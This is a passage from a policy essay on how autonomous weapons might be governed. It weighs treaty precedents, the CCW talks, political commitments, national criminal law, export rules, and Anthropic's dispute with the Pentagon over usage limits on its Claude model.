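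Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a correct suspicion went unresolved for more than a decade. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in 1992. If a government says its commander approved the strike on the bus, that claim will be just as hard to contradict unless the treaty gives the neighbour a right to demand the record.

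The Mine Ban Treaty comes closest to a rule requiring a human decision. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) points out that the treaty already separates weapons by who sets them off. It bans mines that explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" but not those that a soldier detonates by remote command. Some mines allow both. A soldier can fire the American Claymore, for example, by hand or rig it to a tripwire, much as the battery's crew can use Approve or Free. The treaty permits such a mine only if a soldier detonates it, and some parties have altered theirs so that a tripwire no longer works. States accepted this distinction even though nobody can see from a distance which way a unit has rigged a mine. The treaty is weaker evidence that states would comply, because one mine rigged the wrong way would seldom change a battle.

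Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the mine ban treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they concluded that they needed every weapon available. They did at least announce their decisions and wait six months instead of laying mines in secret. Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw while it was at war, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text doesn't allow. A state that has promised human approval under an AI treaty might also decide that it needs every weapon available if an enemy outside that treaty were using Free.

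New START shows why a rule on software needs continuous evidence. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to let them resume. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States could assess that claim for a while because it had years of earlier data and satellites could still see silos and submarines. If the battery's government stopped handing over records but promised to keep using Approve, its neighbour's information would be out of date the next day.

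### With the major powers or without them

The CCW's November 2026 mandate gives states two more years of drafting by consensus, so supporters of a strict rule have to decide whether to keep waiting. Bruun and colleagues describe two alternatives. States could take the work to the UN General Assembly, where decisions don't require consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions.

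The General Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. A treaty on autonomous weapons may have enough votes to pass the same way. In December 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, 164 states supported a resolution that called for completing the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". Six states voted against it, including Russia, Israel and the United States, and China abstained. The United States had supported the previous year's resolution.

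Support for a binding treaty is smaller but growing. Midway through the Review Conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its own count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If at least 86 of those states belong to the CCW, they make up two-thirds of its parties, though they would still have to break with consensus to use their majority. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists seven states that led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. None of the seven is among the countries named most often in reports of autonomous weapons in combat.

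The main objection to a treaty without the major powers is that the states most likely to use the Free setting would stay outside it. The treaty could still require its parties to have a person approve every attack and give other states the right to see the records. But parties that border those outside states might later leave, as several of Russia's neighbours left the Mine Ban Treaty. Allies of the United States would also need to know whether they could share a command centre with American crews using a prohibited setting. The cluster munitions treaty solved a similar problem by letting its parties fight alongside states that had not joined.

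A CCW protocol would have the opposite weakness. If it kept the content of the text that the United States and Russia accepted in September 2026, the battery could still use Free wherever its government judged the effects lawful. Both powers would be parties to the treaty, but it would change little about what they do. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly overstated, since the parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but that protocol mostly concerns clearance after the fighting.

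Defenders of the CCW can reply that a weak rule may become stronger once every state has joined. The history of landmines partly supports them. The CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines in 1996, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined the stricter version. None of the five has joined the 1997 ban. But states don't have to choose between a weaker rule that major powers accept and a ban that they don't. The ban came a year and a half after the stricter protocol, and the two now bind different groups of states to different levels of restriction.

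A treaty outside the CCW can also influence states that never join. The United States limited its use of anti-personnel mines for years without signing the ban, but it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. The stigma against mines restrained it only until there was a serious military need, and autonomy is more useful to armies than mines are.

On this evidence, supporters of a strict rule have more to gain from negotiating outside the CCW than from accepting a protocol that permits Free everywhere, provided they keep taking part in Geneva. An outside treaty would also let willing armies try out engagement records and witnessed tests with each other. It would be much more useful if it included at least one pair of rivals with weapons like the battery, because a strict rule would hardly be tested among states that don't own such weapons or don't fear each other. The case for waiting would be stronger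 if the United States or Russia had shown any willingness to accept a requirement to approve each attack, but neither has.

### Commitments without a treaty

Governments can also make political commitments, which are public promises that create no legal duty. They can be made quickly because no parliament has to ratify them, but a government that breaks one damages only its reputation. In the deterrence condition, both p and C are usually small, so these promises last mainly where B is small too.

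The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, have produced several such texts. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 80 states present signed the text, according to Ermert. Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. The text recommends that governments assess risks before they deploy a system, and that armed forces document their decisions so that people can later establish who was responsible. An engagement record would be one way to document them. The text does not give other states a right to see the documents, so the record would help the battery's own army investigate the bus but would not help the neighbour do so.

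The United States and China made a narrower promise in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither can check what the other has built into its command system. The promise is still plausible because a leader gains little from letting software start a nuclear war and has a strong interest in avoiding a false alarm. An army that is short of crews has much more to gain from Free, so the nuclear promise is weak evidence that an unverified rule on ordinary strikes would hold.

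President Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his summary that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

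The battery could use all three settings under Bessent's wording. A strike on one launcher is hardly a major operation, and even under Free a human is involved, because the commander draws the box. Almost any army could say it already complies. The understanding could still be useful if officials wrote it down and defined what counts as "major" and what the person has to decide. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, but without a text, each government could later give a different account of what was agreed.

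### Law inside each state

National law can apply directly to people whom a treaty reaches only through their government. A parliament could make it a crime to enable Free without authorisation or to destroy an engagement record. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines is a precedent, since it requires states to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in violation of its rules.

The deterrence condition also applies to individuals. A crew that switches to Free to avoid a few hours of tedious work gains very little, so even a modest chance of prison may stop it. Criminal law deters much less when the government orders the switch, because the same government controls the prosecutors. The officers might still fear prosecution by a later government or in a foreign court, but they would also face punishment for disobeying.

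Existing criminal law doesn't quite fit a weapon that chooses its own targets. Human Rights Watch explains that commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates over whom they have "effective command and control". That doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and software can't commit one. A specific offence, such as attacking without the required human approval, would avoid the problem. Prosecutors would have to show only that nobody had approved the target, not what anyone expected the munition to hit.

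Internal policy offers less protection than a statute because the official who wrote it can usually change it. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) argues that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on speeding up AI "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement. "Apparently" is a necessary qualification because Directive 3000.09 still contained that requirement, and the order to revise it came only in June. But a rule is weaker if a memo can leave officials unsure whether it still applies.

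Policy also needs people to carry it out. The audit office of the US Congress reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Only three of ten authorised posts for responsible AI were filled in February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Export rules can affect what other armies own. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, an exporting state has to assess whether the buyer might use the weapons to violate IHL, and must refuse the sale if there is an "overriding risk". The assessment doesn't have to cover whether a person approves each attack, but an exporter could add that condition itself by selling the battery with only Approve installed and a physical circuit that blocks unconfirmed strikes. The buyer could still replace the circuit or go to a less demanding seller.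 The United States and Russia, two of the largest exporters, are not parties to the treaty.

### A supplier's conditions

Companies can set conditions too, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main test of whether they hold. According to Anthropic's court petition, which Bot Mutiny summarises, the Pentagon began using the company's Claude model in March 2025 under terms that restricted its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Six months later, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those two.

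In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of military work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Human Rights Watch writes that OpenAI accepted "any lawful use".

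The Pentagon argues that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It also fears that a supplier who disapproves of a mission could make its software fail. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a Pentagon memo that cites Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails. The memo also cites an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested in court that the exchange was a misunderstanding.

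Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that it stated its limits openly. It says it has no remote "kill switch" and cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on classified systems. It also argues that the government punished it for its public views on AI safety.

Each side has won in court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and blocked the wider ban on Anthropic's products. Her ruling still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals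 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The rulings can stand together because the two laws define the risk differently. The appeals court read the 2018 law as covering any supplier who can manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic has no kill switch, but pointed out that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage, and that a contractor that openly enforces its own terms has done neither. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

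Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

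Whoever wins, the dispute has already shown that one supplier's refusal can do little to keep people in charge of a weapon. The Pentagon had a replacement the same day. If five companies could supply the software and each had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3 percent of the time. A refusal has more effect when the company's product is much better than its rivals', or when engineers elsewhere share its doubts, but rivals can catch up and engineers can change jobs.

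Anthropic's terms would also have covered only part of the problem. They restricted autonomous warfare, so they would have ruled out Free but not a commander who approved each of Claude's suggestions in three seconds. And if Anthropic can't access the model on classified systems, it would depend on the Pentagon or a contractor to report violations.
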